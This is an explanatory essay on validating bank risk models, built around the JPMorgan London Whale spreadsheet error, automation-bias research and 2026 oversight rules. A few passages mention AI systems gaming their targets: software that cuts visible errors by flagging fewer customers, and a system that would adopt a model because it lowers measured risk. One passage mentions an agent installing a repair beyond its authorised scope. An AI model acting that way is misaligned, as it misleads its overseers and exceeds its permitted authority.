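Requiring an expert to read every test result helps only if experts read them well, and at JPMorgan, the largest US bank, they did not. In January 2012 its model reviewers approved a new way to measure the risk of a portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts that pay out when companies default. The measured risk fell by half. The portfolio then lost at least $6.2 billion, and the press called the affair the "London Whale" after the huge positions of one of the traders.

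Two investigations from 2013 describe what happened. A task force of JPMorgan's own managers conducted the first. Fortune (2013) reported criticism of this arrangement and noted that much of the blame fell on junior staff and on executives who had already left. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations conducted the second, published as *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*. It gathered its own evidence on the trading and the risk limits but relied heavily on the task force's account of the errors inside the model.

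### A portfolio over its limit

The portfolio belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invests deposits the bank has not lent out. The portfolio originally protected the bank against defaults. According to *A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress-testing* (2018), by the end of 2011 managers expected credit conditions to improve and wanted less protection. Selling the positions could have cost up to $590 million, so the traders added new positions that should have offset the old ones. The Senate report says the portfolio's face value tripled in three months, from $51 billion to $157 billion. The bank had authorised the trading that led to the losses.

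Value-at-risk (VaR) estimates the loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed over a given period. JPMorgan calculated it over one day at 95% confidence, so a VaR of $100 million meant that the bank should lose more than $100 million on about five trading days in 100.

By mid-January 2012 the office's VaR was above its own limit of $95 million and had pushed the whole bank above its limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, agreed to a temporary limit of $140 million in an email that read "I approve." Staff already expected a new model to lower the figure, and one internal message forecast a 44% drop to $57 million. On January 27 the office's VaR was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one.

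### How the model passed review

A mathematician in London developed the new model. *The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) reports that he had worked for a company that built analytical models, but he had never built a VaR model before. The task force found that he had asked for more support than he got. He also reported to a trader who oversaw the portfolio.

The 2012 risk model ran through a series of spreadsheets, and someone had to copy data from one to the next by hand. The bank's Model Review Group, which JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) describes as independent, noticed this during its review. It approved the model anyway, on the understanding that the Chief Investment Office would automate the calculation, but the office never did.

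The reviewers also required only limited back-testing (comparing past VaR figures with the gains and losses that followed) because the office lacked the data for more. They didn't compare the new model's results with the old model's because they reasoned that the new model was more sophisticated and should therefore be more accurate.

The reviewers were under pressure to finish. On January 23, the trader told the developer to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation", in an email quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. The task force found some evidence that this pressure sped up the review and may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook the operational flaws. The reviewers formally approved the model a week after the email.

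Nobody else in the office was well placed to object. According to the finance magazine CFO, the task force found that the office's risk committee met infrequently and that some of its risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices. A new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up the positions.

JPMorgan's independent reviewers found and documented a weakness in the model, but they did not provide effective challenge because the bank started using the model without fixing it.

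### A sum in place of an average

In May 2012 JPMorgan disclosed the first $2 billion of losses and went back to the old model. The switch raised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. Reviewers then re-examined the abandoned model and found more errors. The worst, in a passage reprinted by the New Statesman (2013), was in the calculation of how much a rate had changed, where the spreadsheet subtracted the old rate from the new one and then "divided by their sum instead of their average".

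Some of these rates measured how likely companies were to default. Suppose one company's rate goes from 4% to 6%. The average of the two is 5 and the sum is 10:

intended: (6 − 4) / 5 = 0.40, a rise of 40%

actual: (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.20, a rise of 20%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so dividing by the sum halved every change the spreadsheet calculated. A model that uses these halved changes will also estimate volatility at half its true level.

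This error may not fully explain why VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The traders thought the old method was too conservative, so the new one might well have produced a lower figure even without mistakes. Campbell (2016), in *How to Keep Your Spreadsheets Out of the Headlines*, writes that the error led to a significant understatement of the risk. The task force was more cautious, concluding only that the error had probably lowered VaR. It could not say by how much, whether the error affected every contract, or when it had entered the spreadsheet. If the error appeared after January 30, the reviewers could not have caught it before approval.

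The low VaR did not cause the losses by itself. Managers could not have predicted a loss of $6.2 billion over several months from a one-day figure of $132 million. But that figure would have kept the office above its limit, so they would have had to cut the positions or raise the limit again and justify the increase.

### What tests and rules could have caught

Automated checks could have found some of these failures without human judgement. A test that entered a move from 4% to 6% and checked that the answer was 40% would have exposed the averaging error. Run every day, it would have caught the error whenever it appeared. Fortune also mentions an overworked employee in London who pasted in the wrong figures. A program could have compared those figures with their source.

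Mistakes like these are common. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports an average error rate of 3.9% of cells, which is close to the rate for lines of program code. If a result depends on 25 cells and errors are independent, the chance that at least one cell is wrong is 1 − 0.961²⁵, or about 63%.

Software can find some of these errors without being given the right answer. *ExceLint* (Barowy, Berger and Zorn, 2018) describes a program that looks for formulas that don't match their neighbours. In one spreadsheet, it found a total that covered four weeks, while the five totals below it left out the last week. The program might have helped at JPMorgan if only some of the formulas divided by the sum. If they all did, they would have matched, and it would not have flagged them.

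Back-testing is more general because nobody has to guess the fault in advance. Losses should exceed a correct 95% VaR on about three days in 60. If the VaR is half what it should be, and gains and losses are normally distributed, losses will exceed it on about 12 days in 60.

The daily gains and losses came from the traders' own valuations of their positions, which were too favourable. JPMorgan later cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million because it no longer trusted those valuations. A separate team was supposed to check them, but the US securities regulator, the SEC, found this control ineffective. According to the Senate report, the team accepted prices within a set distance of the market midpoint. The traders could therefore repeatedly choose the favourable end of the range, and the differences added up to about $500 million. Software with the same tolerance would have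 accepted the same prices, unless someone had also programmed it to count how often they favoured the traders.

Other failures called for a firm rule about approval, because the reviewers already knew the relevant facts. The bank could have refused to use any model that depended on copying by hand, or any that had not run alongside its predecessor for a month. It could have made the approval expire if the office missed the deadline for automation. Software can enforce such a rule by blocking the model's output, and a trader cannot pressure software. But the trader would have asked for an exception, so the rule would have held only if the person who could waive it refused.

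### Why had the risk fallen?

Managers had been told to expect the fall in VaR, so an automatic alert would have given them no new information. Someone could have closed the alert by writing, truthfully, that the model had changed. The bank needed a person to ask why VaR had halved while the portfolio was growing, and to keep asking after hearing that the new model was more sophisticated.

The bank had plenty of evidence to prompt the question. According to the Senate report, the office breached its various risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Another of the bank's models estimated the loss in a very bad year at $6.3 billion. A senior risk manager in the office wrote that the numbers looked "like garbage", but the estimate turned out to be very close to the actual loss.

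This episode gives little support to either side of the argument about automation. A model produced the right warning, and an expert dismissed it. But an automated system designed to bring VaR below the limit would have installed the new model immediately, because the new model did bring VaR below the limit. Akhtyamov's simulated sanctions software failed in a similar way when it reduced visible errors by flagging fewer customers.

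With hindsight, a bank can turn the missing question into a rule. For example, if a model change lowers measured risk by more than a quarter, the bank could require a month of running the old and new models in parallel and an explanation of why their results differ. Software can calculate the difference and block the change, but someone still has to judge the explanation.

### How much experts differ

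JPMorgan's reviewers were in a hurry, and the bank wanted a lower risk estimate. Even without those pressures, experts disagree a lot when given the same data.

The largest study of this in finance is *Nonstandard Errors* (2024), by Albert Menkveld and several hundred colleagues. They gave 164 research teams the same records of 720 million trades in European stock-index futures, covering 17 years, and asked them to test six hypotheses, including whether the market had become more efficient. Each team chose its own methods and estimated the average change per year.

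An ordinary standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample of data to another. Menkveld and colleagues measured how much estimates varied between teams that had the same sample, and called this the nonstandard error. Gao and Xiao (2026) report in *When AI Analysts Disagree* that it was about as large as the ordinary standard error, and that the study took 343 researchers and about 27 years of work. After the teams received comments from reviewers and saw the best-rated papers, the spread fell by roughly half. Participants had underestimated how much the teams would disagree.

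Suppose one team finds that trading costs rose by 2.4% a year, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. The usual 95% range is about 0.4% to 4.4%, so the rise looks real. If the choice of team adds an independent error of the same size, the combined error is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points. The range becomes roughly −0.4% to 5.2%, so costs may not have risen. A reader who sees only one team's report cannot detect this added uncertainty.

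Gao and Xiao ran a similar study with 150 AI agents, using ten years of trades in a large US fund. The agents disagreed too, often for reasons that were easy to identify. For trading volume, the middle half of their estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Whether an agent measured volume in shares or dollars explained 95% of the variation. Among agents that made the same choice, that range was at most 0.25 points.

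Both ways of measuring volume are defensible, and validators often face choices like this. If a credit model underestimates defaults only on its largest loans, its error may look small to a validator who counts loans and large to one who counts dollars, so the two may disagree even if neither has made a mistake.

Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either. When other AI agents reviewed the reports, the spread hardly changed. It shrank a lot when the agents saw five top-rated reports, but mostly because the agents copied those reports. The agents also explored fewer methods than human teams do. A bank that replaced several validators with copies of one agent might therefore get more consistent answers that are no better.

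AI agents can also expose choices that human reviewers let through. Gao and Xiao took ten empirical studies from a leading management journal and had one agent list reasonable ways to analyse each one. A second agent removed the invalid analyses before anyone saw a result. The main finding kept its direction and statistical significance in 78% of the remaining analyses for one study, and in none for two others. In three studies, the second agent rated the original researchers' headline choice of analysis as invalid. The agents may have misjudged whether some analyses were valid, but the process cost only tens of dollars per study. When people and agents checked the same work within this system, the agents found the substantive errors first.

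Business experts also differ in their judgments of the same case. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55%, for example $9,500 from one underwriter and $16,700 from another.

Banks need to measure how often their validators agree with each other before they can interpret how often software agrees with a validator. If an automated diagnosis matches one validator's view 75% of the time, and a second validator would also match the first 75% of the time, the software is about as good a substitute as a colleague, even though 75% sounds mediocre.

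### Does a signature add protection?

Many banks plan to let software recommend a fix and have a validator approve it. The validator sees the recommendation before forming an opinion, which makes independent judgement harder. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite good evidence against it.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from a language model. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The researchers put errors into the advice on three cases for half of the doctors, chosen at random. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. If both groups did equally well on the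 three cases with sound advice, the bad advice lowered scores on the other three by about 23 percentage points.

Experience gives some protection against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The table shows how often the radiologists were right.

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
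|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 45% |

The most experienced group resisted bad suggestions about twice as often as the least experienced group, but still got more than half of the scans with bad suggestions wrong.

People are also less likely to object when objecting takes more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. In a bank the difference in effort is much larger. A validator can approve a fix with a signature, but to reject it she has to write a finding, defend it to the developers and perhaps delay a product.

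A reviewer can make the result worse by rejecting good recommendations. Suppose software proposes 1,000 fixes, of which 50 are harmful and the rest are good. A validator catches 30% of the harmful ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. She stops 15 harmful fixes, lets 35 through, and blocks 95 good ones. Her review is worthwhile only if the 15 harmful fixes would have done more harm than the 95 good ones would have done good.

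In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help on tasks where people were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. As AI improves, more tasks may fall into the second group.

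These studies mostly involved short tasks. Validators usually have days or weeks and can run their own tests, which should help them. But a validator who approves dozens of small automated fixes a week would be in much the same position as the people in the experiments.

### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green argues that a weak human check can be worse than none. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. The policies make it easier to adopt flawed tools, because officials can answer any objection by pointing to the human in charge. When something goes wrong, that person is blamed rather than those who chose the tool.

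Part of this fits JPMorgan well. Approval on January 30 turned the low VaR from a number produced by a trader's subordinate into the official figure, and anyone who doubted it then had to argue with an independent review group. The bank's managers made a similar mistake with their own controls. According to the SEC, on the day JPMorgan disclosed the $2 billion loss, it also reported that management had evaluated its disclosure controls and found them effective.

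Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and then to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. He doesn't propose letting algorithms run unsupervised, and the argument does not show that banks should drop human review. The Risk.net study found that few banks have such evidence about their human checks on generative AI. Whatever the law requires of the person who signs off on a fix, a bank learns very little about the fix from the signature unless it knows how often that person catches bad ones.

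### When reviewers do catch the machine's mistakes

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault.

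They had two advantages over the doctors and radiologists. They had information that did not depend on the score, such as what the caller had said, and disagreeing with the software was a normal part of their job. JPMorgan's reviewers had less of both advantages, because they had little independent evidence about the new model without the old model's results or a proper back-test, and the people who wanted it approved were pressing them for an answer.

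Accountability can reduce reviewers' errors, depending on what the bank holds them responsible for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, used a simulated flight task in which the automated advice was sometimes wrong. Participants made fewer errors if they knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A manager who asks validators only how many reviews they finished this month does not give them that incentive.

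The order of work matters too. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways to make people think before accepting an AI system's advice, such as requiring them to give their own answer first. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were just shown the AI's explanation. But participants liked the most effective designs least, so a bank that lets its staff choose the most convenient screen may get the weakest review. The equivalent for a validator would be to write down a diagnosis before opening the software's.

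Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Raymond Panko (1999) had students look for planted errors in a spreadsheet. Students working alone found 63% of the errors, and groups of three found 83%. If the students' misses had been unrelated, groups of three should have found about 95%, because all three students would have missed the same error about 5% of the time (0.37³). Some errors were hard for everyone, and several AI agents can similarly miss the same errors.

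A bank can measure the reliability of human review the way it would test an AI validator. Suppose it mixes 40 harmful recommendations into a year's real ones without telling the validators which they are, and withdraws any approved ones before they take effect. If the validators refuse 36, the review is a strong control. If they refuse four, the bank should give them more time or better evidence, or stop counting their signature as a safeguard.

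That test would not have caught everything that went wrong at JPMorgan, where reviewers saw the manual spreadsheets and approved the model anyway. So the bank should also record what happens after a validator objects: how often developers fix the problem before the model goes into use, how often a manager overrules the objection, and how many promised repairs are overdue.

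## Who must answer for a model under the rules of 2026

None of the main rules and guidelines in the US, India, Britain, Canada and the European Union requires a person to interpret every test result. Such a requirement would have settled much of the argument about automation. Regulators more firmly require people at the bank to answer for its models, but they mostly don't specify how much those people have to read.

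### The US guidance of April 2026

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in 2011. It was the main US text on model risk management for fifteen years. It was formally advice, but banks treated it much like a rule. On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

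Both versions recommend effective challenge, but the wording changed. In 2011 the agencies described it as the work of "objective, informed parties". They now describe it as the work of "objective experts", performed by "individuals" with enough expertise, independence and standing. It is hard to see software as an individual with standing in an organisation, though it might pass as an informed party. The new wording is weak evidence of what the agencies want, because they left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance and may not have had automated validators in mind.

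Other passages leave room for automation. The agencies write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk staff, and they do not specify who must read a test result.

The guidance is also unenforceable, so everything it says about validators and effective challenge is a recommendation. A US bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for ignoring it, although a footnote preserves the agencies' power to act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

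Under the 2026 rules, the only guidance for generative and agentic AI is that a bank's own governance should determine the controls. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of such systems. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objected that bankers would have to sort out agentic AI by themselves.

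### When the validator is an AI agent

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to validate its XGBoost credit model. The guidance covers the credit model, including how to challenge it, but excludes the agent, so the bank has no advice on how to test the agent.

Someone still has to test the agent. If it overlooks an input that leaks the answer, the bank will use a faulty model to make loans. The regulators could treat that lending as an unsafe practice, whatever they call the tool that missed the fault.

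How well the arrangement fits the guidance depends on who does the critical analysis. The bank follows the guidance if the agent gathers evidence and drafts a report, and a validator examines the evidence and reaches her own conclusion. If the agent reaches the conclusion and the validator signs it after reading a summary, a person has approved the model but has not really challenged it. A bank that lets the agent approve models alone departs from the guidance but does not break any rule.

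An agent that proposes a repair becomes one of the repaired model's developers. If the same agent then validates the repair, the bank loses the independence that the agencies recommend, even if the agent is called a validator in its instructions.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on November 4 as Bulletin 2026-54, partly filled the gap with a framework for examiners, the officials who inspect banks. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI of any kind.) In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. Examiners may also consider the "transfer of agency", roughly how much the bank lets the system decide and do on its own.

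A system's technical sophistication matters less than what it can do. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reproduces the framework's four illustrative risk tiers. The table's last column applies these tiers to validation, which the OCC's examples do not cover.

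| Tier | Typical features | Some of the OCC's examples | A comparable validation task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly, with high impact and little chance of reversal | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions | Replacing a live credit model without review |
| 2, high | Acts directly or gives influential advice while a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting, changes to internal code | Recalibrating a model within approved limits |
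| 3, moderate | Gives advice that a person must approve, with reversible effects | Summarising documents for credit memos | Suggesting a diagnosis and a repair |
| 4, low | Takes no action and sees no customer or financial data | Answering employees' general questions | Explaining a statistical test to a validator |

The same language model could do all four validation tasks. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, points out that changing an agent's authority can change its risk even if the underlying model stays the same. A bank that tested an agent as an adviser therefore has to assess it again before letting it install repairs.

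A repair can be harder to reverse than it seems, because restoring the old model doesn't undo the decisions already made. If a bank receives 300 applications a day and discovers a bad recalibration after two weeks, it can restore the old model within minutes. But it then has 4,200 decisions to review, and some of the people it refused will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene. Both need the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt what the system does, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. The OCC warns against reducing their role to "a nominal click".

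Capacity is the easiest of these conditions to check. Suppose an agent proposes 60 repairs a week, a proper check takes 45 minutes, and the validator has ten hours a week for the job. She can properly check only 13 repairs, so if she approves all 60, she approves 47 without a proper check, however expert she is.

The OCC suggests that a bank define an agent's purpose in testable terms, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). For example, "may raise predictions by up to 10% if fewer than 1% of the values in the bureau's feed are blank" is a limit that software can enforce and an auditor can check afterwards, while "helps to maintain credit models" is too vague to test.

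An action outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even if its result looks reasonable. EvalRx improved Gemma's understanding of recordings by 17 percentage points without a supported diagnosis. If a bank had authorised only repairs with a supported diagnosis, installing that one would have been a control failure despite the gain. This strictness seems right for a bank, because an agent that exceeds its authority and gets a good result may exceed it again and get a bad one.

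### What examiners can insist on

The framework creates no new duties. Mayer Brown notes that the OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, and Steptoe adds that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use the framework to assess their own AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists suggestions such as an accountable executive and an owner for each use of AI. The independence of validation may vary with the consequences, so a bank could reasonably require less independence in the lower tiers.

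Examiners can still ask questions, but their power to demand changes is limited. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported that AI had become a standing topic in the OCC's and Federal Reserve's routine examinations, mainly as fact-finding. Since November 2, 2026, OCC and FDIC examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that a bank fix a problem, only for an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk. They could not issue one just because a validator clicks through 47 repairs a week, but they could if one of those repairs led the bank to break lending law or put enough money at risk.

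This gives banks a lot of freedom to automate validation, but it also means that regulators may put little pressure on a bank to fix a weak arrangement until it has done damage.

### India, Britain, Canada and the European Union

The other four authorities differ most in which parts of their texts are binding. The table covers only the provisions relevant to automated validation.

| | Binding | Recommended or expected | Left to the bank |
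|---|---|---|---|
| India | No fixed standard or starting date | Human oversight and checks of AI output; board approval of the policy | What oversight consists of, and whether to have a kill switch |
| UK | Senior managers' legal duty to take reasonable steps | A senior manager responsible for model risk; independent validation | How much of validation to automate |
| Canada | No separate legal penalty attached to the guideline | Controls in proportion to risk, from May 2027 | Which steps need a person |
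| EU | Human oversight of high-risk AI, once the duty applies | Technical standards that help firms comply | How often a person reviews the output |

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), published its final guidance on December 3, 2026. The June draft was tougher. Business Standard's *RBI propose norms to manage AI/ML related risks for regulated entities* (2026) reported that the draft would have made human oversight of AI-driven decisions mandatory, with reviews designed to counter automation bias and decision fatigue. A board committee would have reviewed the validation reports on high-risk models before a bank used them.

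The RBI kept human oversight in the final version but not uniform standards for it. Kumari (2026), in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*, describes human oversight and verification of outputs as additional requirements for AI that generates content or acts by itself. Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility* reports that the RBI calls the whole text guidance, sets no date for it and declines to standardise human oversight or kill switches, so Kumari's word "requirements" seems too strong. An Indian bank that uses a validation agent should have someone oversee the agent, but the bank decides what that person does.

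The RBI holds a bank accountable for the outcomes of any outside company's model it relies on, even if the company won't reveal how the model works. In that case the bank may validate the model by comparing its outputs with benchmarks, back-testing it and checking its stability, all of which software can do well. High-risk models still need approval from a committee of senior managers.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. SS1/23 applies to banks that use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. The PRA expects each bank to make a senior manager responsible for the whole model risk framework. It also expects whoever approves a model to ensure that developers carry out the validators' recommendations. JPMorgan's managers failed to ensure this for the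 manual spreadsheets.

SS1/23 is a statement of expectations, but senior managers' duties come from legislation. If a bank breaks a regulatory requirement in an area a senior manager is responsible for, the regulator can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The regulator has to prove that the manager failed to take those steps.

Under Canada's Guideline E-23, which takes effect on May 1, 2027, banks and insurers should manage each model in proportion to its risk. The risk rating can reflect how autonomous the model is. The Canadian supervisor explicitly includes AI in its definition of a model. The PRA's definition is also broad, covering outputs in words as well as numbers.

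An agent that writes validation findings would therefore probably count as a model in Canada and Britain, but the US guidance excludes it. A British bank would have to list the agent among its models, rate its risk and have someone validate it. People can test the agent on planted faults and real cases before the bank uses it, and again after important changes, without repeating all its work, so the requirement needn't create an endless chain of validators.

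Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most demanding provision, because it is law and describes what the human overseer must be able to do. It covers high-risk AI, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

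These duties were due to apply to credit scoring from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to December 2, 2027.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to interpret and override a high-risk system's output, in proportion to the risk. Except for some biometric systems, it does not require them to review every result. An agent that only validates models is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, since it assesses a model rather than a person. But if the agent changes a credit model, the changed model must satisfy Article 14, and a substantial modification requires a new compliance assessment. For systems that keep learning, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider specified in advance from this reassessment, much like the FDA's change plans for medical devices. The Act therefore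 allows automated repairs, but mainly those that people anticipated.

### Reasons, sanctions and the power to stop

People who oppose automated validation often argue that software can't be accountable. This could mean that it can't give reasons, that it can't bear a penalty, or that it can't take responsibility for stopping a model. Each claim implies that a person has to do something different.

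If software had responded to the earlier credit model's broken data feed by raising every prediction, the predictions would have been too high once someone repaired the feed, and the bank would have wrongly refused 500 people.

US lenders must tell applicants the main reasons for a refusal, and Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) notes that the OCC rates AI systems partly on whether their outputs can support such notices. Feature attribution might correctly identify the number of missed payments as the main reason for one applicant's score, but it would not show that the applicant would have been accepted without the recalibration.

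The bank also needs to know why the software chose that repair. A good system can record the error it found, the test it ran and the limit it applied, and may do so more reliably than a busy validator. The record might read "predicted defaults were too low, and recalibration reduced the error on held-out loans". Though accurate, this doesn't justify the repair, because a broken data feed would produce the same result. Someone who knows the other possible causes has to either review the repair or write the tests that must come before it.

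Sanctions are different, because software has no salary, licence or reputation to lose. The bank can pay compensation, and a regulator can fine its managers. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them could not get into their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the supplier that ran the platform. He had relied on the supplier's assurances without getting enough evidence that the supplier was ready.

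The power to stop a model is the easiest of the three to automate. Software can halt lending at any hour when a tenth of the values in a feed are blank, and nobody can pressure it to wait. But a person still needs the authority to stop the software and to decide whether the bank should go back to the old model, review applications by hand or stop lending for the day.

A bank can easily give these tasks to people who can't perform them. The validator who signs each repair may have no power to stop the model, while the executive who has that power may hear about the repairs only once a quarter. If something then goes wrong, nobody at the bank will have both understood the problem and had the power to prevent it.

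Software can't bear sanctions, but it doesn't follow that a person must interpret every result. That would follow only if it were unfair to sanction someone who hadn't read the results themselves.

### The responsibility gap

In an influential 2004 paper, *The Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine can predict how it will behave, and an operator who ignores the instructions takes responsibility for the result. But a machine that learns during use changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible, and that society must therefore give up such machines or accept that sometimes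 nobody is responsible for the harm they do.

The argument fits some of these systems. When an agent invents a repair for a credit model, the company that trained the agent knows nothing about the bank's borrowers, and the bank may not know why the agent chose it.

A bank can be responsible for what its software does even when it can't predict the software's behaviour. It can't predict which recalibration will go wrong, but it can predict that some will, and that a broken data feed is a likely cause. It can also decide whether to let the software act, how large a change to allow and how soon to check the result. If it makes those decisions carelessly, it is responsible for the harm that follows, much as a lender is responsible for careless lending even though it can't predict which borrowers will default.

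Compensation depends even less on prediction. Employers often have to pay for harm that their employees do at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The law could treat a bank's software agents the same way. The bank's duties to its customers already apply whether a person or a program made the mistake.

Some of the gap remains, because an agent can cause harm that no expert foresaw even if the bank tested it well, set narrow limits and monitored the results. The bank can compensate its customers, but nobody may deserve blame. This also happens without AI, since careful validators sometimes approve bad models. Matthias's argument applies most strongly to agents with few limits on what they can do, because their owners can foresee little about how they will fail.

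### The moral crumple zone

A bank that worries about having nobody to blame may put a validator's name on every repair, which can make things worse. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how people with little control over an automated system end up taking the blame when it fails. Elish compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

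One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. They then made the accident worse by reducing the flow of emergency cooling water. Early accounts concentrated on these mistakes, but the people who designed the panel had given the operators misleading information.

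A validator can easily end up in the same position. Her screen shows a green mark next to "repair passed on held-out data". She takes it to mean the repair is sound, but it means only that the error decreased on loans with the same faulty inputs. If the repair later causes harm, the bank can point to her approval, although someone else chose the test, designed the screen and decided that she should approve 60 repairs a week.

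The OCC's four conditions are a fair way to judge how much blame such a reviewer deserves. Most of the responsibility belongs to whoever gave her the job if she lacked the information or time to find the fault, but she deserves much of it if she had both and didn't look. The conditions don't protect her in practice, though, because they are only suggestions for examiners, and a bank under investigation has a strong incentive to emphasise her signature.

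### The owner of an automated control

Banks and brokers already rely on automated controls that nobody supervises case by case. Since 2011, US brokers with direct access to stock exchanges have had to use software that blocks orders above preset limits. A person could not check thousands of orders a second. The broker answers for the controls, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

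Knight Capital was the first company penalised under that rule, and its case shows why an owner needs to understand the system. On August 1, 2012, Knight's trading software sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. A technician had installed new code on only seven of eight servers, and the eighth was still running an old function. According to the SEC, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff had the authority to intervene but did not understand what they were stopping, and they made the losses worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The SEC fined the company $12 million.

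The owner of an automated repair system can answer for it in the same way, without reading every test result. She doesn't need to know how each tree in an XGBoost model works. But she should be able to answer questions like these:

- Which changes may the software make, and how far can they add up?
- Which causes does it check for before it recalibrates a model?
- How often did it miss faults that the bank had planted, and in how many trials?
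- Which groups of customers would a bad repair hurt first, and who would notice?
- Who can stop it on a Saturday night, and what will the bank use instead?

An owner who lets the software raise predictions by up to a tenth of their current value at each step also needs to limit the total change. Ten increases of the full tenth would turn a prediction of 4% into 10.4%, because 1.1¹⁰ is about 2.6.

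These are questions for an expert. An executive who can only repeat the supplier's answers is in roughly Abarca's position. Naming her as the owner adds someone to sanction but does little to protect customers. An executive can rely on specialists for the details, as long as she can tell when their evidence is weak and has the authority to turn the software off until the evidence improves.

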